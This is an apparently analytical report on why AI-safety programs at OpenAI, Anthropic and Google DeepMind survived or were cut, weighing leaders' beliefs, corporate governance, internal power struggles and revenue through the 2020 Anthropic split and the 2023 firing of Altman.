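# Why Some AI Company Safety Programs Lasted and Others Were Cut: Leaders' Beliefs, Governance, Power Struggles and Revenue

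## Four explanations and what counts as survival

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable AI models. They also employ researchers who study how those models could cause serious harm, such as by deceiving their testers, helping someone make a weapon or escaping human control. Much of this research brings in no revenue. Three companies have done it long enough to have a track record: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google's DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Some of their safety programs have run for about a decade, while others lasted less than a year.

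Four explanations might account for why some safety programs lasted and others were cut. Leaders may differ in how seriously they take the danger. A company's legal structure may protect its programs or leave them exposed. A program's survival may depend on whether the executive who backs it wins internal fights. Or it may depend on money. After the fact, almost any closure can be blamed on a careless chief executive, a weak board, a lost fight or a product division that wanted the resources. A fair test therefore requires deciding, before examining any case, which programs to include, what counts as survival, and what each explanation would predict.

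### Which programs count

A non-product safety program is a team or research line that aims to reduce risks from AI and whose output the company neither sells nor needs in order to ship a product. OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in 2023, is a clear example. Its job was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. No such systems existed, so neither customers nor product releases depended on the team's work.

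The survival of work on training from human feedback reveals very little about a company's commitment to safety, although the technique began as safety research. People rate a model's answers, and the developer then adjusts the model to give highly rated answers more often. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that the technique also made models far more helpful. A raw language model continues a text, while a model trained this way responds to what the user is asking for, which made chatbots usable. A company would therefore keep the people who do this work even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

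The distinction changes the totals a good deal. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, and the largest group, 39 percent, dealt with better ways of using human feedback. Some of that work is far from any product, such as research in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Still, a company with many safety papers may have only a few that it would not have funded for commercial reasons anyway. Delaney and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between research that makes models safer and research that makes them more capable.

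Testing models for dangerous abilities before release falls between product and non-product work. Testers check, for example, whether a model can help design a biological weapon or copy itself onto a new server. Customers don't buy these tests, but a company may need them to release a model, depending on the place and the year. The European Union's code of practice, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it, calls for a full risk-management process before a developer releases one of the most advanced models in Europe. California now makes developers publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Both sets of rules date from 2025, so a company that kept a testing team in 2022 did so by choice, while a testing team in 2026 exists partly for compliance. It makes sense to count testing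 as non-product work for the years in which a company could have released models without it, and after that to count only testing that goes beyond the rules. Even a team that survives may do work of little value, since companies have an incentive, as Delaney and colleagues note, to write tests that their own models will pass.

### What survival means

In this report, a program survives if it keeps its mandate, staff, compute and authority. Its mandate is the job the company has publicly or formally given it. Its compute is its share of the company's computing power, mostly specialised chips. Its authority is its ability to change a decision, for instance by delaying a release.

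A company can cut a safety program's mandate, staff, compute or authority without cutting the others, and this happens more often than headlines suggest. Suppose a company has a safety team of twenty with a published mission, a promised allotment of chips and a head who reports to the chief executive. The company ends the team. Twelve members move to groups that train the next model, where they keep studying roughly the same questions, and eight resign. A reporter writes that the company has disbanded its safety team, and a spokesperson says that it has reorganised its safety work to bring it closer to the models. Both are telling the truth, because the reporter is describing the mandate and the spokesperson the remaining staff. Neither mentions the chips or who can now hold up a release. Such a program has been "absorbed", meaning that its work continues inside other teams after the separate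 team and its mandate are gone. It has usually lost its authority too, since its former members now answer to managers with other goals. Evidence is needed to establish how much staff and compute it has kept.

Conversely, a team can keep its name and web page while its chips go elsewhere. At a growing company, a team's compute can also increase while its share of the total falls. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that puts 50 percent of its compute into making models more capable, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety, while its total supply doubles every six months. If the safety share fell from 5 percent to 3 percent over one doubling, a team that had 5 of the company's 100 chips would have 6 of 200, which is 20 percent more chips but a 40 percent smaller share. In Gan's model, progress on safety depends on the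 share of compute, not the amount. Share also seems the better measure of survival, since experiments on bigger models need more compute. Companies rarely publish either number for a single team, so compute is the hardest of the four marks of survival to check.

### The three companies and their legal forms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business has been a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group since October 2025, controlled by the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and current and former employees and investors the remaining 47 percent. Yet the Foundation alone appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. Nonprofit control means that a body with no shareholders,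 whose directors must serve a stated mission, picks the people who run a company that does have shareholders. This is unusual even among AI companies that took the same corporate form, as Fortune (2025) noted. One weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to oversee.

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. It too is a public benefit corporation. Martin Cid Magazine reports that Amazon and Google were early backers, investing billions of dollars each. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as the largest public offering in history. The founders keep 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, and its nearest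 equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 as an ordinary private company. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI group, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a conventional corporation with the usual duties to shareholders, so no nonprofit or trust oversees DeepMind, and its owner's charter includes no public benefit. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but the motto was never legally binding (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

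Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. OpenAI describes the form as requiring a company "to advance its stated mission", which is a little stronger than the statute's duty to balance.

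Enforcement is weak. Members of the public cannot sue a company for neglecting its mission, because its directors owe them no duty to pursue it. Only shareholders can sue, and only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, stock worth $2 million if that is less. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June 2026. At that value, shareholders of an unlisted company would need about $17 billion of stock to sue. Anthropic's shareholders have needed only $2 million since it listed. Even when shareholders can sue, a safe harbour protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must also report its progress to shareholders every two years, but its own board chooses the standards.

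For thirteen years, no Delaware court ruled on what these duties require. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, summarises the first ruling, issued on July 29, 2026. A private company had raised money on terms that would lift its investors' holding from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other shareholders sued the directors who negotiated the deal. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price for shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must instead balance all three interests. He or she applied the safe harbour and dismissed the case.

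So the public benefit form allows directors to fund a safety team that loses money but doesn't require them to. Directors of a conventional corporation have much the same freedom in everyday budgeting. The difference matters when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022, whatever they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit charter aims to avoid that situation. But few safety teams are cut in takeovers. If structure protects them at all, the protection more likely comes from who chooses the directors, and the three companies differ on that.

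### What each explanation predicts

The first explanation is leaders' risk beliefs, meaning how likely and how severe founders and chief executives think an AI catastrophe is. Their statements are a poor measure of these beliefs, because nearly everyone at the top of these companies has made alarming ones. Delaney and colleagues observe that reducing large-scale AI risk was an important motive for founding all three companies, but a shared motive cannot explain why their programs fared differently. Sacrifices, such as delaying a release or turning down revenue, are better evidence. If beliefs decide, programs should last under leaders who have already made such sacrifices, and a program's fortunes should change when such a leader leaves or has a change of mind. The evidence of belief has to come from outside the program itself, because otherwise the argument is circular.

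Anthropic's research output is weak evidence that beliefs matter. The company produced roughly two thirds of the papers that Delaney and colleagues found on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Customers hardly notice such work, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain the emphasis better than commercial incentives in general. But they left values out of their analysis, partly because it is unclear how a general worry about catastrophe leads a company to prefer one line of research over another.

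The governance explanation focuses on who can dismiss the chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a typical startup as one where venture investors take board seats along with their shares and the board answers to shareholders. No one on such a board has a natural reason to defend a team that earns nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each added a body that answers to a mission. If such a body matters, programs should do better under it, cuts should follow when it is weakened, and it should occasionally intervene visibly when managers put pressure on a program. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* proposes a subtler version, in which a company's design influences how its board frames decisions, even without any intervention.

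Some lawyers expect the reverse. In an abstract that LexBlog reproduces, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard call the people in these bodies "self-appointed mission guardians". They find only one earlier case of guardians who could override investors, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. They argue that those guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. If Fried and Reiter are right, a strong mission body should bring turmoil to a company's safety programs along with the rest of its business.

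The third explanation is internal power struggles. A program has a sponsor, usually a founder or a senior researcher, and its standing rises and falls with the sponsor's. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within five days. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, credits his return to Microsoft, which was both investor and supplier, and to a workforce that the company could not replace. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not make the dismissal last without the support of people who could walk out. If struggles like this decide which programs survive, a program should shrink within months of its sponsor's defeat or departure, even though the charter, the revenue and the leaders' stated views have not changed. This prediction is specific about timing, but it is only a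 prediction if someone identified the sponsor beforehand, rather than working out who lost from which teams closed.

Revenue is really three explanations, and people who say "it was the money" seldom say which they mean.

Under the payoff explanation, a program survives if its results help to sell products. Delaney and colleagues rate research lines by three benefits: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful models. Human feedback scores well on all three. Research on whether models seek power scores badly, because the danger lies mostly in the future and a model less inclined to pursue long-term goals may also be worth less to customers. They did not expect companies to gain much more reason to pursue three lines: safety by design, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and "model organisms", which are small models that researchers deliberately make misbehave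 to study them. This 2024 forecast is unusually useful because later events can prove it wrong. The payoff can also be negative. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that companies may hold back from researching or publicising findings that would hurt a product's adoption or its treatment by regulators.

In the slack version, growing revenue lets a company afford programs that earn nothing. This idea has precedents in economics. Gan cites growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a society benefits less from further consumption as it grows richer, so it moves resources toward safety.

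In the crowding-out version, growing revenue hurts these programs because products compete with them for the same compute, staff and attention. Anthropic has told investors, in a filing that Gan quotes, that its compute is "a single, fungible pool" and that demand has historically exceeded the compute available. In a company like that, chips used for safety experiments could have served paying customers, so the company gives up more revenue to run those experiments as its products sell better.

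The last two versions, slack and crowding-out, make opposite predictions about the effect of revenue growth. If revenue doubles, slack predicts that safety's share of compute and staff will hold steady or rise, while crowding-out predicts that it will fall. Which effect is stronger plausibly depends on whether the company can buy more chips. If it can, the extra revenue can fund more compute for every team. If it can't and its capacity is sold out, compute for new demand has to come from some team's allotment. A "revenue explanation" that doesn't specify the version can't be proved wrong, because slack would explain every program that grew and crowding-out every program that shrank.

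Gan's figures complicate the crowding-out explanation. Gan cites one leading lab's 2026 accounts, in which serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending. If that is typical, a safety team may compete for chips mainly with work on the next model, and it could be crowded out just as easily at a company with no customers.

### Comparing so few cases

Each of the four explanations can be favourable to a program or not, so there are sixteen possible combinations, and more once revenue is split in three, but only three companies to compare. There are more programs than companies, but programs in the same company share leaders, a board and funding, so they are not independent trials and statistics cannot settle the question.

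The remaining method is the one John Stuart Mill described in 1843, which is to find two cases that are alike in all but one respect and, if their outcomes differ, suspect that respect. The best pairs are two teams in the same company in the same year. If one lasts and the other closes, the chief executive's general view of risk, the legal structure and total revenue cannot explain the difference, because both teams had the same ones, but payoff and sponsors can. Governance is much harder to isolate. Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ in structure, but also in age, in leaders and in how they make money. Comparing OpenAI before and after its 2025 restructuring has a similar problem, because much else changed there in the same years.

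A few cases can refute the claim that a condition is sufficient or necessary for a safety program to survive, because one counterexample is enough. If a company under nonprofit control closes a safety team, nonprofit control is not sufficient, and if a team lasts ten years inside a conventional corporation, mission governance is not necessary. Governance could still make the difference in combination with other factors, but a handful of cases provides much less evidence about that.

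The explanations also overlap. Anthropic's founders believed AI was dangerous and then wrote the company's rules. Work on the Long-Term Benefit Trust had been under way "since the birth of Anthropic", according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and Time reports that the company chose its structure so that it could develop AI without cutting corners for profit. When a safety program survives there, the founders' beliefs and the company's governance could both explain it. Only a conflict would distinguish the two explanations, such as the trust overruling the founders or a program outlasting the founder who cared about it. Money also shapes structure. Altman conceded to reporters in 2025, according to Fortune, that raising funds would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a fully normal company.

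News coverage overrepresents safety programs that were cut, because closing a team leads to resignations, leaked memos and articles, while renewing its budget gives reporters nothing to cover. Anyone who gathers cases from the news will therefore find too many closures and will tend to blame them on whatever the closed programs have in common, without noticing that the surviving programs share it. Lists of published research, like the one Delaney and colleagues compiled, partly correct for this, since a team that keeps publishing presumably still exists. But they miss whatever companies keep private, which may be a lot.

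Finally, most inside accounts come from people who left. They know things that outsiders don't, and they often gave up money to speak. But they tend to be the people who lost the argument, so they are likely to emphasise power struggles and leaders' bad faith over duller causes such as a shortage of chips. People who stayed usually have shares and confidentiality agreements, and company statements tend to have the opposite bias. The safest evidence is what both sides accept, along with documents written before the dispute began.

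## OpenAI's first safety researchers and the 2020 split

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned with a group of colleagues to found Anthropic. Several of them had led OpenAI's safety work. Some of that work stopped after they left and some grew, so we can compare programs at the same company in the same years. Reporters published many details of the dispute behind the split only in 2026, and their accounts rely heavily on the notes and memories of people who left and now compete with OpenAI.

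### Safety work before the split

Amodei, who has a doctorate in biophysics, joined from Google in mid-2016 and led OpenAI's safety team until 2018. The team's most influential work was on training from human feedback. In a 2017 demonstration with DeepMind, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip after a person had picked the better of two short video clips of its movements about 900 times. By 2020 a seven-person group, the Reflection team, was using the same method to train language models to write better summaries. Chris Olah led interpretability, which then mostly meant finding out what made particular neurons respond in networks that recognise images. Jack Clark ran policy.

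Amodei also did as much as anyone to make OpenAI's models powerful. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal essay arguing that a model's intelligence depends mainly on its scale, according to Long Yue's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kevin Roose's investigation for The Atlantic, which drew on more than 150 interviews. He then drove the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known. The split was therefore a division among the model builders, not a case of them overruling a cautious minority.

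The first serious quarrel was over how to raise money. As Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, was withdrawing in 2017, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, came up with what staff called the "countries plan", under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026), Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council as the buyers, and Amodei considered quitting. In an email that December, Amodei warned that the plan would feed an arms race and undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Executives eventually dropped the idea. OpenAI's spokesperson told Roose that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling the technology to any country.

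### The Charter

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that it still cites. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe, but it didn't promise any team a budget or a share of compute.

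In the Charter's most unusual commitment, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. People at OpenAI called this the merge-and-assist clause, although the word "merge" does not appear in it. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safe enough, how close it was and what form the help would take, and the Charter named nobody who could hold the company to the promise. Still, taken literally, it was a promise to give up the lead, which any investor would want to know about.

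### The capped-profit company and the Microsoft deal

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars, largely for compute. In March, OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, that capped investors' returns. First-round investors could get back at most 100 times their investment, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the Charter came before their returns. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing.

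Holden Karnofsky was one of the five directors who did not work at OpenAI. He had founded a philanthropic organisation concerned with AI risk, and he was married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI. The conversion went ahead, but Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report in a New Yorker investigation, quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, that Karnofsky objected to it because it undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record him voting against it. A lawyer for the board then said that a dissent might invite further investigation of the new structure, and the minutes record an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it supplied the minutes. The minutes can't settle the matter because their accuracy is in dispute, and Karnofsky's family tie to Amodei gives each side a reason to doubt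 the other.

Microsoft then negotiated a $1 billion investment. Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei gave Sam Altman, the chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands, with keeping the merge-and-assist clause at the top, and that Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By their account, Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him, and Altman acknowledged it only after another colleague confirmed it. Altman has told the magazine that he doesn't remember this.

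Roose's version, as Long Yue relays it, differs on an important point. In it, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had insisted on a veto. Amodei concluded that Altman had either given way to get the deal done or never raised the issue, and had then lied about it. In the other version, Altman denied that the term was there, although it was in writing. In both versions, Amodei asked for one thing and Microsoft got the opposite, so that part is probably reliable, but what Altman said about it is much less certain.

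The clause remained despite the veto. OpenAI could still have stopped training new models and handed its research to a safer rival without merging. But a merger was the most likely way to step aside, and Microsoft could now forbid one. OpenAI went on presenting the clause as a safeguard for years, for instance in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company gave up its commitment to step aside.

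### The departure

Relations began to sour before the Microsoft deal, and much of the trouble had little to do with safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amodei was angry in 2018 at being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama, and that he and his sister Daniela had kept Brockman off the language-model project in an early dispute. In November 2019 Altman made Amodei vice president of research and promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. The truce lasted a few months, until Altman called in the Amodeis and accused them of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback, which they denied. He named another executive as his source, but when Daniela fetched that executive, she said she knew nothing about it. Altman told the New Yorker that he remembers the meeting a little differently and that he accused them only of "political behavior".

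Other disputes were more directly about safety. Roose reports that Amodei asked Altman which customers had approval to test GPT-3 before its release, received a list, and later found a longer list. Late in 2020 Amodei set conditions for staying. He wanted the safety team to have a veto over new products, which he expected Altman to refuse. He also wanted to report directly to the board and would not work with Brockman.

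When Altman did not agree, the two sides negotiated what they called the divorce. The departing group could recruit from OpenAI for a few weeks, then had to stop for a year. They could take some internal research documents. Both sides also promised not to disparage each other, so their friendly public statements of December 2020 are weak evidence about the split. OpenAI (2020) wished the group well and said their project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

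Seven people announced their resignations at a staff meeting, and others followed. Commenters in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* used public posts and LinkedIn profiles to compile a list of departures, which included Clark, Olah, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell.

### What became of the work

Most interpretability research at OpenAI ended after the split. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed this in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), which he wrote to correct rumours about his employer. Several members of Olah's team had stayed, but most of them were working on other things. Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft of the post, so Hilton was probably not exaggerating out of hostility. The same month, OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022)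 that it was "currently underinvested" in interpretability, and it invited applications.

The program had lost its leader and its mandate, and much of its remaining staff had moved to other subjects. Other teams mostly did not continue the work. After a long lapse, OpenAI researchers returned to it in May 2023, publishing a method for using GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. Meanwhile, Olah rebuilt his line of research at Anthropic, where it became one of the company's best-known programs.

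Work on training from human feedback, by contrast, continued at OpenAI and grew. Hilton counted seven members on the Reflection team at the time of the split, of whom four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic. By then the team was called Alignment, and he estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers, compared with 100 people working on capabilities and 15 on policy. His count may cover more than the old team did, but the increase from seven is too large for that to explain all of it.

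By then OpenAI was selling a model trained with the method. The model, InstructGPT, was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and people preferred it to an ordinary model 100 times its size. The extra training used less than 2 percent of the compute that GPT-3 had needed, plus about 20,000 hours of human labour. OpenAI reported that its customers, on average, also preferred InstructGPT.

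Both the payoff and power explanations fit the decline of interpretability, which lacked a commercial return and had lost its leader, Olah. The Reflection team helps separate the two explanations because it also lost its leader. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021, and Jan Leike, who had only recently joined according to a commenter in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, took over alignment. OpenAI replaced Christiano within weeks but had not rebuilt the interpretability program twenty months later. Losing Olah explains why the interpretability work stopped, and the lack of a commercial return is a plausible reason why nobody hurried to restart it.

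Another possible reason is that few people in the world could have led an interpretability group in 2021, and several of them had just gone to Anthropic, whereas more people could have run work on human feedback. Hilton also thought that researchers largely chose their own directions at OpenAI and that the company would have welcomed anyone able to lead a new alignment effort. That opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he warned in March 2026 that he no longer holds many of the views in the piece and that OpenAI's leaders tend to make misleading statements.

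### Belief, trust or power

Revenue cannot explain the split itself. OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020, when it began selling access to GPT-3, so it had hardly any income to pay for safety work or to crowd it out. Investors' money did affect safety, because Microsoft's veto weakened the company's most striking safety promise a year before the first product went on sale. All three versions of the revenue explanation concern sales, so none of them quite covers a company that has to please an investor before it has customers.

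In 2019 the nonprofit had about as much legal control as a mission body can have, and Amodei's brother-in-law sat on its board, but the Microsoft deal still closed with the veto in it. The board also could not make researchers stay, and the interpretability program ended because its leader resigned, without anyone cutting it. Nonprofit control was therefore not enough to keep a safety program going.

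The two sides also largely agreed that AI was dangerous. Altman had written in 2015 that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity because it did not care about us. Sutskever, who stayed, was spending half his time on safety by 2022. The two sides disagreed about what to do. In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei distinguished market companies, which do good by selling products, from public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers as a public service. He put the ideal mix at 25 percent market and 75 percent public good, and he considered OpenAI a market company. This was a real difference of belief, although it concerned strategy and he described it when he was already leaving.

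OpenAI's defenders think the quarrel was mostly about power. Former colleagues told Roose that Amodei used "because of safety" to win any argument, which infuriated people on other teams. Some at OpenAI describe the siblings as power-hungry and fond of displaying their virtue. Amodei's final terms could support that reading, because a safety veto and a direct line to the board would have given him a great deal of control. It also counts in OpenAI's favour that none of the Reflection team's seven researchers joined Anthropic, as at least some presumably would have if OpenAI had become impossible for people who took safety seriously. Hilton cautioned that this fact alone doesn't give the full picture.

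Distrust of Altman seems the better explanation of why Amodei left when he did. If status had been his main concern, promotion and equal publicity should have satisfied him, but they did not for long. In 2019 he considered moving to DeepMind, which belonged to Google and had no charter or nonprofit above it, so a mission-bound structure can hardly have been his first requirement. He wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." This is one side's account, and rivals easily come to think each other dishonest. But Sutskever, who was never a close friend of Amodei's and whom Amodei had not wanted in charge, had reached a similar judgment by 2023, when he compiled some seventy pages of messages for the board that fired Altman.

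## OpenAI's nonprofit board, the November 2023 firing and the 2025 restructuring

On paper, the board that received Sutskever's messages had more power over OpenAI than any investor did. Lawfare describes its directors' main task as ensuring "safe AGI" rather than raising the value of shares. They could hire and fire the chief executive, and they could declare that OpenAI had built AGI, which would end the right of its partners, including Microsoft, to use its technology. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

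Few people could force the directors to use these powers. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so usually only its own directors and the state attorney general can sue when the board neglects the mission. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, thought attorneys general were too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits.

The directors also knew little about the company they controlled, which made it hard for them to enforce safety reviews. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by thezvi, describes an employee stopping another director, Tasha McCauley, after a meeting to ask if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released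 an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing.

### Five days in November

Toner testified that the firing began with a conversation in which Sutskever expressed serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about them for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had doubts too. She told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", according to an Atlantic report cited in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025).

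Sutskever sent the board his seventy pages as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Those pages and Amodei's earlier notes contained mostly small examples, such as Altman allegedly offering the same job to two people or misrepresenting safety requirements, and no single item was damning. Sutskever concluded that this behaviour made OpenAI a bad place to build a safe AGI.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, gave no examples, and made Murati interim chief executive. On a call afterwards, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him saying that he couldn't change his personality.

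Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He maintains that he was ready to accept the decision until others fought back, although he says his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. Fortune (2026) reports from the trial evidence that at one point he texted Murati to ask if things were going "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

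Over the weekend the board negotiated with Altman, then replaced Murati as interim CEO with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman (Fortune, 2023) and assured all OpenAI employees of jobs there. By Monday hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him, including Sutskever, who had voted to fire him three days earlier. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed.

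Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. Of the directors who had voted against Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board. Fan and Nguyen note that Altman later regained his seat. Sutskever's departure left Superalignment, the safety team he co-led, without its sponsor on the board, and OpenAI dissolved the team the following year.

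### The inquiry and the trial

The new directors had promised to investigate Altman's conduct. According to thezvi's summary of the New Yorker's reporting, the inquiry looked only at narrow claims of possible crimes, aimed to acquit him, and produced no written report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had heard the findings orally. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the inquiry's integrity might require another one.

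Without a report, the best public evidence is sworn testimony from Musk v. OpenAI. Elon Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In recorded testimony, Murati said she worried that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Former directors and executives said he resisted the board's oversight. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

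Murati and Sutskever have both founded rival AI companies, which gives them some reason to make Altman look bad. But Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging the company. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether Altman and Brockman had turned a charity to profit without Musk's knowledge, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors.

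Toner attributed the firing to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor rather than to any single act. The nonprofit's most dramatic use of its power was therefore over whether the directors could trust their chief executive, not over a safety team's budget or the release of a particular model. That trust still matters for safety, because directors can't oversee safety reviews if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

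### Why a legal right can be unusable

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" for a different problem. Their 2017 paper, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, describes a listed company that can either make $100 without harming anyone or make $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. The first choice is better for society, which gains $100 instead of $90, and shareholders who care enough about the damage would vote for it.

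A bidder who cares only about money could offer $120 for the company and announce that anyone who refuses will later have to sell for $110. Each small shareholder knows that one decision won't affect the outcome and so feels no responsibility for it. If the bid succeeds, $120 is better than $110. If it fails, the shareholder can take the $120 and buy the shares back for $100. So everybody would sell, including people who would have voted against the bid, and the bidder would make $30 by making the company dirty. Directors who expect this have a reason to choose the dirty option themselves. Hart and Zingales add that American law now makes such bids difficult, but that drift may continue because many directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price.

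No bidder could have taken over OpenAI by buying out its investors, because they did not elect the board. In a December 2023 Harvard Business Review article, reviewed in Jotwell, Tallarita argued that Microsoft could instead hire Altman and his colleagues, which would be like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. A company's charter does not stop its people from taking their knowledge to a company without such a charter. If so, the board's right to overrule staff and investors may be worthless in practice, because using it destroys what the board controls. Tallarita also doubted that tighter contracts would help, since investors would put their money into companies with looser ones.

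This argument assumes that OpenAI's value could move elsewhere, and good evidence supports that. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft already had rights to the technology and supplied the servers. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Still, the staff never had to carry out their threat, and we don't know whether Microsoft could have absorbed 770 people and kept them working together.

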